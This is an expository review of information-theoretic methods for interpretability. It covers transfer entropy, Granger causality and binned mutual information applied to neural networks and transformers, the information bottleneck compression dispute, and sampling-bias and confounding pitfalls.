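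*On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality* (Sultan and Ombao, 2025) trains a single network to forecast all the time series together, then compares its errors with and without the past of one series. On simulated series with known links, this method separated true links from false ones perfectly when two series shared a cause or an effect, and less reliably when three series formed a chain. *TREET* (2024) uses a transformer to estimate transfer entropy between time series outside the network. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses language models to estimate how much one speaker's words help predict another's.

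These results describe the brains or conversations that produced the data. They don't show which parts of the network influence other parts. Sultan and Ombao intervene on their network's input by hiding one series from it, but their finding about the brain is still observational because nobody intervened on the brain.

### Feedback connections in an image classifier

In *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*, Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017) used transfer entropy, computed from a network's own activations, to decide where to add connections from later layers back to earlier ones. The network was AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier that passes activations only forward. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes.

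They treated the order of the images as time. For each of 1,280 nodes in layers 2 to 5, they recorded a 1 if the activation exceeded 0.001 and a 0 otherwise. A node's past was its value on the previous image of the same class. For pairs of nodes in non-adjacent layers, they also conditioned on nodes in the layers between. They averaged the result over the ten classes and added a small feedback connection wherever the average was below 0.9, with larger weights for connections that spanned more layers. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 94.62% without further training.

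The arrangement of the feedback clearly mattered. Giving every feedback connection the same small weight raised accuracy only to 87.1%, and shuffling the feedback weights across the network cut it to 18.3% on average. But it is doubtful that transfer entropy explains the improvement. The rule adds feedback where transfer entropy is *low*, and Herzog and colleagues explain that this favours pairs in distant layers, because conditioning on the layers between them lowers transfer entropy. Shuffling disrupts this preference for distant layers as well as the choice of pairs. A better control would have kept the distances and chosen the pairs at random, but they report no such control. They also computed transfer entropy on the complete dataset, including the test images and their labels, which could have inflated the test accuracy.

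The transfer entropy values are hard to explain. Herzog and colleagues report a mean of 0.8 before they added feedback, when the maximum for a two-state target is 1 bit. In any image classifier, the true transfer entropy is zero if the images arrive in random order, and with 6,000 images per class, chance would raise the estimate for two neighbouring layers to only about 0.0002 bits. For a mean of 0.8 to be right, the activations on one image would have to almost determine which nodes respond to the next, and the paper describes no ordering of the images that could have this effect. The values probably reflect something other than transfer entropy, so the gain in accuracy is not evidence about which nodes influence which.

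### Transfer entropy in the weight update

In ordinary training, each weight changes in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error $C$ grows with that weight. Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021), in *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, multiplied this change by an extra factor:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial w}\,(1-T)$$

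Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $T$ is the estimated transfer entropy between the two neurons that the weight connects. The networks had one hidden layer. Each neuron's series had one entry per training example, which was 1 if the neuron's output exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The source was the neuron in the later layer, and the target was the neuron in the earlier layer on the next example. Because the examples came in random order, one example could affect the next only through the weight changes made between them.

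On a toy problem, learning whether two binary inputs differ, the modified network needed an average of 62 epochs (passes through the training data) and the ordinary one 250. However, the ordinary network learned faster at a higher learning rate than the comparison used. On ten small standard datasets, the modified network needed fewer epochs every time. The average fell from 37.5 to 6.2 in the best case, but only from 7.4 to 6.9 on another dataset. The modified network was more accurate on six datasets and less accurate on four. The epoch counts exclude the preliminary training that supplied the values of $T$.

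Moldovan and colleagues also report that many values of $T$ were negative and that some reached −6 or 6. Transfer entropy is never negative, and with a two-state target it cannot exceed 1 bit, so these numbers are not transfer entropies. In the formula, a value of −6 makes a step seven times as large, and a value of 6 makes it five times as large in the wrong direction. They noticed that negative and large values accompanied better scores, which suggests that the benefit came from the changed step sizes. They also tried one fixed value for every connection, which could have shown whether the estimates mattered, but they give no figures for this control.

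*Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie, 2024; first published in a journal in 2021) extends the same team's work to larger image classifiers. They estimated transfer entropy only between the last two layers, from windows of 90 to 4,000 images, and used it to scale the weights themselves instead of the weight changes.

| Dataset | Target accuracy | Epochs with / without transfer entropy | Total training time with / without (seconds) |
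|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 5 / 6 | 10,550 / 492 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97% | 23 / 28 | 1,720 / 1,162 |
| STL-10 | 98% | 5 / 7 | 128 / 53 |
| SVHN | 94% | 9 / 11 | 4,587 / 5,369 |
| USPS | 99% | 3 / 3 | 1,138 / 102 |

The method saved up to five epochs but reduced training time on only one of five datasets. Training diverged when the team calculated transfer entropy from the convolutional layers, which do most of the image processing. Applying the correction to a network already trained without it gave results that varied from run to run.

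Moldovan and colleagues found that accuracy still improved considerably when they used only a random tenth of the neurons. They compare this to dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and describe transfer entropy as a smoothing factor. That description fits the results, and a smoothing factor can work even if its values are unrelated to influence.

### Transfer entropy plotted during training

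The team's later paper, Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024), *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, plots transfer entropy during training without changing the training. They averaged the estimates over all pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. The average fell during each epoch, followed the network's error closely on larger datasets, and was highest between the last layers. They interpret the fall as a sign that the network is compressing its input, an idea from the disputed studies Geiger reviewed. They did not intervene on the networks, and they caution that transfer entropy is "not a definitive test for causality".

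Part of the fall in transfer entropy in the small networks may be a statistical artefact. Moldovan and colleagues calculated it after every training example, from a series that seems to have grown during the epoch, and short series give inflated estimates. For two unrelated two-state series of $N$ samples, Barnett and Bossomaier's result implies an average estimate of about $1/N$ nats, which is 0.07 bits after 20 examples and 0.007 bits after 200. The estimate would therefore fall during every epoch even if the neurons' outputs were unrelated.

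This is consistent with one of their own experiments, which used a fixed window of 20 examples on a small network. The average transfer entropy hardly changed over 200 epochs, although the network reached 97% accuracy within the first ten. The artefact cannot explain the fall in the larger image classifiers, where the series had a fixed length. But many properties of a network change as its error falls, so a curve that follows the error doesn't show that one layer's influence on another has changed.

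### A test against known wiring

*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019) compared transfer entropy with the true influences in small artificial brains, which none of the studies above did for their networks. Each brain had 16 two-state neurons connected by logic gates, and its wiring came from simulated evolution rather than gradient-based training. The neurons update at every time step and can feed back into each other, so time has its ordinary meaning. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami analysed 98 brains that perfectly detected the direction of motion and 71 that perfectly located a sound.

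They recorded every neuron on all possible input patterns and computed transfer entropy for every pair, using one past value of each neuron. They then compared the results with a map of true influences, which they had derived from the gates. Counting any positive value as a link gave these averages:

| Task | Real links found | Unlinked pairs flagged | Correct links per brain | False links per brain |
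|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detection | 69.8% | 6.4% | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Sound localisation | 80.9% | 15.0% | 21.5 | 34.4 |

Most of the reported links were false, despite fairly low error rates, because unlinked pairs far outnumber linked ones. Some false links ran in a direction that the wiring makes impossible. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute these to accidental correlations in periodic signals, and the missed links to neurons that act jointly on a target. Raising the threshold removes real links as well as false ones.

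These were close to ideal conditions, with no noise, every neuron recorded and a known memory of one step. The results are a reason for caution about maps that have no such check. For example, *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters* (2017) treats high transfer entropy between neurons in evolved networks as causal influence.

False links make up a larger share of the results as real links become rarer. If 2% of the 9,504 possible pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small were real influences and the motion-detection rates applied, the analysis would find about 130 real links and about 600 false ones. The rates for a transformer could be better or worse, and nobody seems to have measured them.

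### Transformers

There is almost no direct evidence on language models. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published Granger test between the internal components of a language model. One doctoral thesis at the University of Central Florida, *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy* (Barham, 2025), applies transfer entropy to them. According to its abstract, the thesis borrows from neuroscience to map information flows between transformer components, and answers criticisms of the measure. Only the abstract is in general circulation, and it names no model or estimator and gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the method works.

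Mechanistic Validity, an online guide last updated in May 2026, collects existing methods for judging claims about circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task in a network. Its page *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* describes a protocol for using transfer entropy but reports no results from it. The analyst estimates the conditional mutual information between an earlier component and a later one, given everything else that could feed the later one, then repeats this on many random resamples of the data and keeps the links that recur. These links are candidates for later interventions, such as activation patching. The page warns that an unrecorded common cause can produce false links. Resampling doesn't remove these links, because they will recur in every resample.

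Another difficulty is that the example command uses only 40 prompts, while a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 132 heads in earlier layers. If each prompt gives one value per head, a linear regression on 131 of those earlier heads will normally fit all 40 of the target head's values perfectly, so adding the remaining head cannot improve the prediction. The protocol would need far more data or a way to condition on fewer components.

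The guide also gives conflicting accounts of what its software calculates. The page above describes a script as estimating conditional mutual information. Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* describes the same script as measuring how perturbations spread to later components, which would be an intervention. Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* describes it as multiplying the source's variance by the squared gradient of the target, or using the share of variance that a regression explains. These quantities can disagree sharply. For example, a component with an exact copy elsewhere has zero conditional mutual information with its target, but the target's gradient with respect to that component may be large.

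Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* applies Granger causality by treating layer depth as time and conditioning on the target head's activation one layer earlier. But a head, like a neuron, has no counterpart in the previous layer.

Several recent studies of language models come close to a Granger analysis. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model how features at one token depend on features at earlier ones. A feature here is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. Writing $z_t$ for the features at token $t$, they fit

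$$z_t = \sum_{\tau>0} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The matrices $B_\tau$ hold the effects of earlier tokens, and $M$ holds the effects within the same token. A penalty keeps most entries at zero. The first term resembles Granger's regression, but Song and colleagues learn the features and their relations together and don't test whether leaving out one feature's past worsens the forecast. All the features also come from the same layer, so they can't influence one another, and a nonzero entry in $B_\tau$ must reflect patterns in the text or shared sources in earlier layers. It can still usefully describe which concepts tend to follow which.

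*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear regression can often predict an attention head's activations from those of a few other heads. The experiments used about 30,000 tokens per model in Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B. The predicting heads could be in the same layer as the target, where good predictions show overlap between heads rather than influence. The regressions also leave out the target's own past activations, which a Granger test would include.

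Other studies use correlation or a different information measure. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each neuron's activations across the tokens of a text as a time series, but links neurons by correlation, which doesn't indicate the direction of influence. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs* (2026) measures synergy between attention heads over time.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to carrying out the plan in the Mechanistic Validity guide. It links features in adjacent layers whose activations correlate across the tokens of a prompt, then sets groups of linked features to zero and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The evidence of causal influence comes from this ablation, and correlation was enough to choose which features to ablate. Transfer entropy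 would have to pick better candidates than correlation does to justify the extra computation, and none of these studies compares the two.

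## Do mutual information results depend on how activations are binned?

To estimate the mutual information of continuous activations, analysts usually start by dividing the range of each activation into intervals, or bins, and counting how often each bin or combination of bins occurs. The width and position of the bins can greatly change the estimate for the same network.

Suppose an activation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the analyst divides that range into 30 equal bins. The binned activation has an entropy of $\log_2 30 = 4.91$ bits, which is also its estimated mutual information with the input, because the input determines the activation. Dividing the activation by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the activation now fills only three of the 30 bins, so the estimate falls to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. The position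 of the bins matters too. If the original activation and the 30 bins had ranged from −1 to 1, the scaled activation would have fallen across four bins, and the estimate would have been 1.92 bits.

Like measurement noise, binning can create false links in conditional measures. Suppose again that $A$ passes its value unchanged to $B$, which passes it unchanged to $C$, and that the value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the analyst records $A$ and $C$ in four bins but $B$ in two, the conditional mutual information between $A$ and $C$ given $B$ is 1 bit instead of zero, because $B$'s bin identifies only which half of the range $C$ is in, while $A$'s bin identifies which quarter. Using the same bin width for all three components has this effect whenever $B$ has a smaller scale than $A$ and $C$.

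### The information plane

The best-known dispute about binning began with *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017), a study of how networks learn. The paper plotted each layer $L$ of a network as a point on a plane, with $I(X;L)$, the layer's mutual information with the input $X$, on the horizontal axis and $I(L;Y)$, its mutual information with the correct label $Y$, on the vertical axis. As the network trained, each layer traced a path across this information plane.

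The idea came from the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and others had proposed in 1999. It holds that a good representation keeps what is relevant to the label and discards the rest of the input, which means minimising

$$I(X;L) - \beta\, I(L;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth.

The network was tiny, with fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Most layers used the tanh function, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. The network had to assign one of two labels to each of 4,096 possible inputs. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, and repeated the experiment with 50 different sets of starting weights.

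Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases of training. During the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label (fitting). Over the following thousands of epochs, the layers slowly lost information about the input (compression). They suggested that compression was largely why deep networks generalise, meaning that they perform well on examples outside the training data. They attributed compression to the randomness of ordinary training, which calculates each weight change from a small random batch of examples. Once the error is small, these changes are mostly noise. In their account, the weights then drift randomly, which causes the layers to lose irrelevant details about the input.

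However, only the binned estimate of $I(X;L)$ can fall. For almost all weights, the hidden tanh layers keep all 4,096 inputs distinct, so the exact value stays at $\log_2 4{,}096 = 12$ bits throughout training.

### Why tanh networks appeared to compress

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an update of a 2018 conference paper. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, and used 100 bins covering the full range of activations seen during training, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in a larger network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using an estimator that adds Gaussian noise instead of binning.

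They explained it with a model of a single neuron that outputs $\tanh(wX)$, where $X$ is Gaussian with variance 1. With 30 bins, the information in the output is as follows:

| Weight $w$ | Binned information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

When a tanh neuron's weight is small, all its outputs lie near zero and share a few bins. A moderate weight spreads them over the whole range. A large weight pushes nearly all of them into the two outermost bins, so the binned output carries little more than one bit of information. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the neuron passes through these stages in order, and the mutual information estimate rises and then falls. With ReLU, the positive outputs keep spreading as the weight grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

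Saxe and colleagues also kept the tanh network the same and changed only the bins. With bins evenly spaced in each neuron's total input, which makes them narrower near −1 and 1 in the output, most layers no longer compressed. With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits, and only the smallest and last layers lost information, near the end of training. The compression phase therefore came from combining tanh with bins evenly spaced in the output.

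Saxe and colleagues also tested the other parts of the theory. Training on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness from the weight changes, gave much the same compression in tanh networks. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training examples, but still compressed. Some networks generalised well without compressing. When they gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, its information about the useless inputs eventually fell, but its total information about the input did not. So learning may still involve ignoring irrelevant details, but the total $I(X;L)$ is a poor way to detect this.

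### Compression in networks with noise

The estimate might still have been tracking something real. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use, which keeps the mutual information finite. A small amount of noise barely affected accuracy. On 10,000 MNIST images, their classifier averaged 50 errors without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and 2,200 with 0.5.

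In the small tanh network of the original study, with a noise level of 0.005, the mutual information rose and then fell in some layers. Plots of the activations showed that it fell because training moved the activations for inputs with the same label so close together that the noise hid the differences between them. The entropy of the binned activations rose and fell in a similar way, so Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies had been measuring this clustering.

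They also found that clustering wasn't needed for good performance. A version trained with a penalty that kept neurons away from their limits showed almost no compression and reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the version that compressed. But a small network with leaky ReLU did compress, so compression doesn't require an activation function that levels off at both ends.

Building the noise into the network removes the contradiction between a falling estimate and a constant true value, but an analyst must still choose the noise level. In the tanh network, a higher level almost eliminated the compression, even though the activations still clustered. The noise already hid differences between inputs of the same class, so tighter clustering of their activations barely reduced the mutual information.

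### The replies

The original study's defenders blamed their critics' estimator. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount the 2017 exchange on the conference paper's public review page. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that "the authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. The critics tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase. A later group applied a new estimator of its own to the disputed example and found both phases. A 2018 version of the original paper kept the claim that training has two phases.

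In 2020, Geiger compared 20 such studies. By Lorenzen and colleagues' count of his results, six studies found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the five, on infinitely wide networks, was by Shwartz-Ziv himself and a different co-author.

Geiger's main conclusion was that plots made with different estimators cannot contradict each other, because they show different quantities under the same axis labels. Most estimators depend on distances between activations, so an estimate can fall because the activations have clustered or merely because they have shrunk. He found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

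His review includes two checks on an estimate. The first is that a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one, because it receives everything through the earlier layer. Yet in one network with a layer of 2 neurons followed by a layer of 12, the wider layer had the higher estimate throughout training because it offered more combinations of bins. The second check is the minimum information implied by a network's accuracy. A network that recognises ten equally common digits with 96.93% accuracy must have at least 3.0 bits about the digit in its last layer, but an estimator with added noise gave about 1 bit for such a network, probably because the noise level was too high.

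Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the dispute without binning the activations afterward. They trained the original tanh and ReLU networks with activations rounded to 256 levels during every forward pass, so the networks themselves worked with discrete values. They could then calculate the mutual information over all 4,096 inputs exactly. Compression appeared in the output layer of both networks and in the last hidden layer of the tanh network, but in no hidden layer of the ReLU network. This supports the critics on ReLU, but it also shows that not all compression was an artifact of binning.

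Nothnagel and Geiger object that such calculations need impossibly large samples. A layer of eight neurons with 256 levels each has about $10^{19}$ possible states, and they estimate that the calculation would need about $10^{35}$ samples. I think this objection is decisive for image data, where the available images are a small sample of all possible ones, but not for the original task, where the 4,096 inputs are the entire population.

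### Too few samples

Even with sensible bins, a limited sample distorts the estimate. Between two unrelated variables, chance alone fills some combinations of bins more than others, and the formula counts this unevenness as dependence. For $a$ bins on one variable, $b$ on the other and $N$ independent samples, the average estimate is approximately

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With 30 bins for each variable and 1,000 samples, the approximation gives $841/1{,}386 = 0.61$ bits, although the true value is zero. The approximation is slightly too low because there is only about one sample for each of the 900 bin combinations. If all bins are equally likely, the average estimate is about 0.7 bits. Reducing the average to 0.01 bits takes about 61,000 samples.

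Transfer entropy needs more data than mutual information for the same number of bins, because it involves at least three variables. With four bins and one past value of each series, Barnett and Bossomaier's formula gives $3 \times 4 \times 3 = 36$ extra probabilities to estimate. Over 100 time steps, the average estimate for two unrelated series is $36/(2 \times 100) = 0.18$ nats, or 0.26 bits. The exact average is again somewhat higher, about 0.33 bits if all states are equally likely, so two unrelated series could easily produce an estimate of 0.3 bits.

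Using fewer bins reduces this error but discards real dependence. Two Gaussian activations with a correlation of 0.9 share 1.20 bits. If the analyst records only whether each is positive or negative, they share 0.41 bits. Estimates therefore tend to be too low with coarse bins and too high with fine ones, and the best number of bins depends on the sample size.

For a whole layer's information about the input, the estimate is too low rather than too high, because it cannot exceed $\log_2 N$ for $N$ inputs. A wide layer usually reaches this limit. Goldfeld and colleagues found that even with two bins per neuron, every layer of an MNIST classifier stayed close to $\log_2 10{,}000 = 13.3$ bits throughout training, which shows only that almost every image produced its own pattern of binned activations.

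### What neural estimators fix

Some estimators avoid bins by training a second network. The best known, MINE, trains it to distinguish true pairs of values from shuffled pairs, and uses its performance to calculate a lower bound on the mutual information. Such estimators can find dependence among many variables, even when there are too many combinations of bins to count.

Trained estimators don't make an infinite quantity finite, however, and they also require choices. Geiger compared three studies that used them on image classifiers. One found compression in the deep layers from the first epoch, one found it mostly in the early layers at the end of training, and one found none unless the training penalised large weights. The third study added noise to the activations before estimating mutual information, and the other two apparently did not.

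McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that any lower bound guaranteed with high confidence for every possible distribution cannot grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples, $N$. If all $N$ samples are different, they could have come from a continuous distribution with unlimited mutual information, or from a distribution with only a few dozen times $N^2$ possible values, which would also rarely produce a repeat. In the second case, the mutual information cannot exceed about $2\log_2 N$ bits plus a small constant. So without further assumptions, no method can certify much more than 20 bits from 1,000 samples, and doubling the certified amount requires roughly squaring the number of samples.

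The theorem allows correct estimates of large values, but their correctness depends on assumptions about the data. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, explicitly assume that the data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the activations. They add noise to the network, compress its activations with another network, and estimate the mutual information from the result. Their results for an MNIST classifier suggest several fitting and compression phases, which seemed to match changes in how quickly the error was falling.

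Butakov and colleagues' method works only if the compression keeps the relevant information. They prove that, for any amount of mutual information between two variables, there is a case in which the linear compression with the smallest average error removes all of it. This can happen because a direction in which activations vary only slightly can carry all of the mutual information.

### Binary networks

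Nothnagel and Geiger avoided most of these problems by training binary networks, which need no choice of bins, and by concentrating on layers narrow enough for mutual information to be estimated. They trained each network on the original 4,096-input task, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, with varying penalties on large weights.

Compression was common, with a layer's information about the input ending at least 25% below its peak in a large majority of the experiments. In one MNIST network, this information ended just above $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, which suggests that the layer had reduced the images to about ten patterns, one for each digit.

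This is better evidence than the binned plots provide, but it differs somewhat from the compression phase reported in 2017. In the networks whose paths Nothnagel and Geiger plot, information was highest in the first epoch. They suggest that random starting weights produce varied, random patterns in binary neurons, but small activations that share a few bins in an ordinary network. The binning may therefore cause the initial rise in the binned plots. Their measure of compression also counts any fall from the peak, even if it partly reverses later.

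Compression did not consistently accompany better generalisation. Nothnagel and Geiger correlated each layer's final information about the input with the network's accuracy on held-out data, across all penalties and starting weights. Of the 19 correlations, 12 were significantly positive, meaning accuracy tended to be higher when the layer had *more* information about the input. Four were significantly negative, as the information bottleneck theory would predict, and three were not significant. The correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.86.

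These correlations depend partly on which penalties the experiment included. A moderate penalty can improve accuracy by removing irrelevant detail, while a severe one also removes useful information, so the same network can show a positive or a negative correlation. Two of the positive correlations came from layers slightly too wide for reliable estimates. But the conclusion that compression has no fixed relation to generalisation doesn't depend on any single correlation, and it agrees with the earlier work on noisy and ordinary networks. It hasn't been tested in large networks because the method cannot measure wide layers.

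### Language models

A language model's layers are far too wide to estimate mutual information by counting binned activation patterns. Recording only the sign of each of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one position would still allow $2^{768}$ possible patterns. Under the sample-size rule that Nothnagel and Geiger use, a billion samples would be enough for only about 19 binary neurons.

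Recent studies of whole layers therefore rely on other estimators. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes the training of language models as lossy compression and reports that pretrained models come close to the information bottleneck's theoretical limit. *FlowNIB* (2025) reports that bidirectional models, which use the text on both sides of a word, retain more mutual information than models that use only the text before it.

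Neither result can be about exact mutual information if the models produce a different last-token vector for each text, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved that standard left-to-right transformers almost surely do. The vector's exact mutual information with the prompt then equals the entropy of the prompts, and its mutual information with the next token equals the prompt's own mutual information with that token. Both values are the same for every such model, trained or untrained, left-to-right or bidirectional.

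Differences between models must therefore come from the estimator's limited resolution or from information it misses. These differences can still be informative. For example, a model may place contexts with similar continuations close together, and this may correlate with better performance. But to show that one model compresses more than another, a study has to rule out a difference in activation scale as the explanation, and the ranking should hold over a range of resolutions.

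Mutual information between individual units of the residual stream is easier to estimate, because each estimate involves only two variables and the true value is usually finite. Two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small have $768 \times 768 = 589{,}824$ pairs of units. With 30 bins per unit and 1,000 tokens, the estimate for unrelated pairs would average 0.6 to 0.7 bits if their bins filled evenly, although the true value is zero. The error could be larger because tokens from the same text are not independent samples.

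The error also differs between pairs. If the analyst uses the same bin width for every unit, units with a small range fill few bins and units with a large range fill many, so a ranking of pairs by mutual information partly reflects the scale of their activations. Bins that each contain the same number of samples avoid this, because rescaling a unit's activations doesn't change which samples share a bin. These bins suit pairs of units but not the information plane, because a single neuron with 30 of them has an entropy of 4.91 bits throughout training.

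High mutual information between the same unit in neighbouring layers may also mostly reflect the unit's old value carrying over, because layers only add to the residual stream. If a Gaussian unit receives an independent Gaussian update with a tenth of its variance, its old and new values share $\tfrac12\log_2 11 = 1.73$ bits. The mutual information rises as the update shrinks, and is infinite if the layer adds nothing.

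## Can a shared source look like influence between two components?

Two components can vary together because both respond to a third, called a confounder, even if neither affects the other. Transformers have many possible confounders because all their components read the same residual stream.

Suppose the stream carries a signal $Z$, such as how formal the text is. Head $X$ in layer 5 and head $Y$ in layer 8 both respond to $Z$, but $Y$ ignores everything that $X$ writes. Each head also responds to other features of the text, which differ between the two heads and act as independent noise:

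$$X = Z + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = Z + \varepsilon_Y$$

Let all of these be Gaussian, with a variance of 1 for $Z$ and 0.25 for each noise term. The correlation between the heads is then $1/1.25 = 0.8$, and their mutual information is

$$I(X;Y) = -\tfrac12\log_2(1-0.8^2) = 0.74\ \text{bits}$$

A real influence could produce the same data. If $Y$ were $0.8X$ plus independent noise of variance 0.45, both heads would have the same variances and correlation as before. No statistic computed from $X$ and $Y$ alone can distinguish the two cases. But raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by 0.8 if the influence is real, and has no effect on $Y$ if $Z$ drives both.

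In *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, Mehler and Kording (2018) argue that a hidden common input could produce the same recordings as any influence of one neuron on another. They add that a hidden source can even reverse the apparent sign of an influence. If one brain state makes neuron A active and B quiet, and another does the opposite, the two can be negatively correlated overall even though A excites B.

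A shared source can look like influence even when the measure takes time into account. Suppose the source $Z$ takes a fresh value at every step and reaches $X$ one step before it reaches $Y$. The past of $X$ then helps predict $Y$, and the transfer entropy is 0.74 bits from $X$ to $Y$ and zero in reverse, just as if $X$ drove $Y$. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) gives the example of breathing, which affects both heart rate and blood pressure. An analyst who records only those two may find a link between them that doesn't exist.

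The obvious remedy is to record $Z$ and condition on it. Only the independent noise terms then remain, so $I(X;Y \mid Z) = 0$. But suppose the analyst has only an imperfect record of $Z$, with independent noise of variance 0.25, the same as in the heads. This record accounts for 80% of the variance of $Z$, and the remaining 20% still drives both heads. The conditional mutual information is

$$-\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1-\left(\tfrac{0.20}{0.45}\right)^2\right) = 0.16\ \text{bits}$$

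With 1,000 samples, chance alone would add less than 0.001 bits to a linear estimate, so the false link would look highly significant.

Elvira mentions two methods, tsFCI and LPCMCI, that can flag a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause but don't recover the cause itself. *Discovering Mechanistic Causality from Time Series* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that distinguishes influence from a shared source in deterministic linear systems. The test requires the cause to be an input that varies freely and the system to follow the same rule at every step. Neither condition holds for attention heads in different layers, since earlier layers determine what a head does and each layer has its own weights.

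### Indirect influence

Chains also create false links. Suppose head $X$ in layer 3 influences head $Z$ in layer 5, which influences head $Y$ in layer 7. If $X$ has a variance of 1 and each step adds independent noise of variance 0.25, $X$ and $Y$ share 0.79 bits of mutual information, even though $Y$ reads nothing directly from $X$.

Elvira stresses the difference between a hidden source and a hidden middle link. When the middle link is hidden, changing $X$ does change $Y$, and the only mistake is to call the influence direct. This mistake is harmless if the analyst wants to know which heads matter to $Y$, but not if the analyst wants to map the network's wiring.

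Conditional transfer entropy removes the false direct link, as conditional Granger causality does. Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014), in *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, define it for any chosen set of components, whose past is $K^-$:

$$C_{X\to Y \mid K} = H(Y_t \mid K^-) - H(Y_t \mid K^-, X^-)$$

If $K$ contains only the target, this is ordinary transfer entropy. If $K$ also includes the middle head $Z$, the value in the chain falls to zero. Including a fully recorded common source in $K$ removes a false link in the same way.

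Choosing $K$ is difficult. Conditioning on every other component is correct in theory but usually needs too much data. Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a component's direct causes are the smallest set of components with the highest causation entropy to it. Their algorithm first adds components one at a time, choosing whichever adds the most information, until none adds any. It then drops any component that contributes nothing once the others are known. In the chain, it would choose $Z$ first, because $Z$ shares 1.29 bits with $Y$, and would then leave out $X$, which adds nothing more.

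On simulated Gaussian networks, this algorithm outperformed conditional Granger causality and transfer entropy. The number of samples it needed depended on how densely the network was connected, not necessarily on the number of nodes. That is discouraging for transformers because a head can read from every head in earlier layers.

The proof also assumes that each direct cause has a detectable effect whatever else is known, which rules out sources that are informative only together. Such an assumption, known as faithfulness, can also fail when one variable raises another directly and lowers it by the same amount through a third, so that the two appear independent. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), who describe this case in *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data*, call faithfulness untestable in practice. In a trained network, it is most likely to fail because components duplicate one another.

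### When conditioning erases a real cause

As in the earlier majority-vote example, conditioning on a duplicate can hide a real influence. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, calculated the size of this effect for linear systems. They start from the response itself. If the target responds to a source $X$ with coefficient $a$, and its own noise is $\varepsilon$, the strength of the response is

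$$F^{\text{op}} = \frac{a^2\operatorname{var}(X)}{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}$$

They compare this with the relative increase in prediction error when an analyst leaves the source out, which they call $F^{\text{GC}}$. The usual Granger value is $\ln(1+F^{\text{GC}})$. The two are related by

$$F^{\text{GC}} = F^{\text{op}}\,(1-R^2)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the source's variance that a linear regression on the other variables in the analysis can predict.

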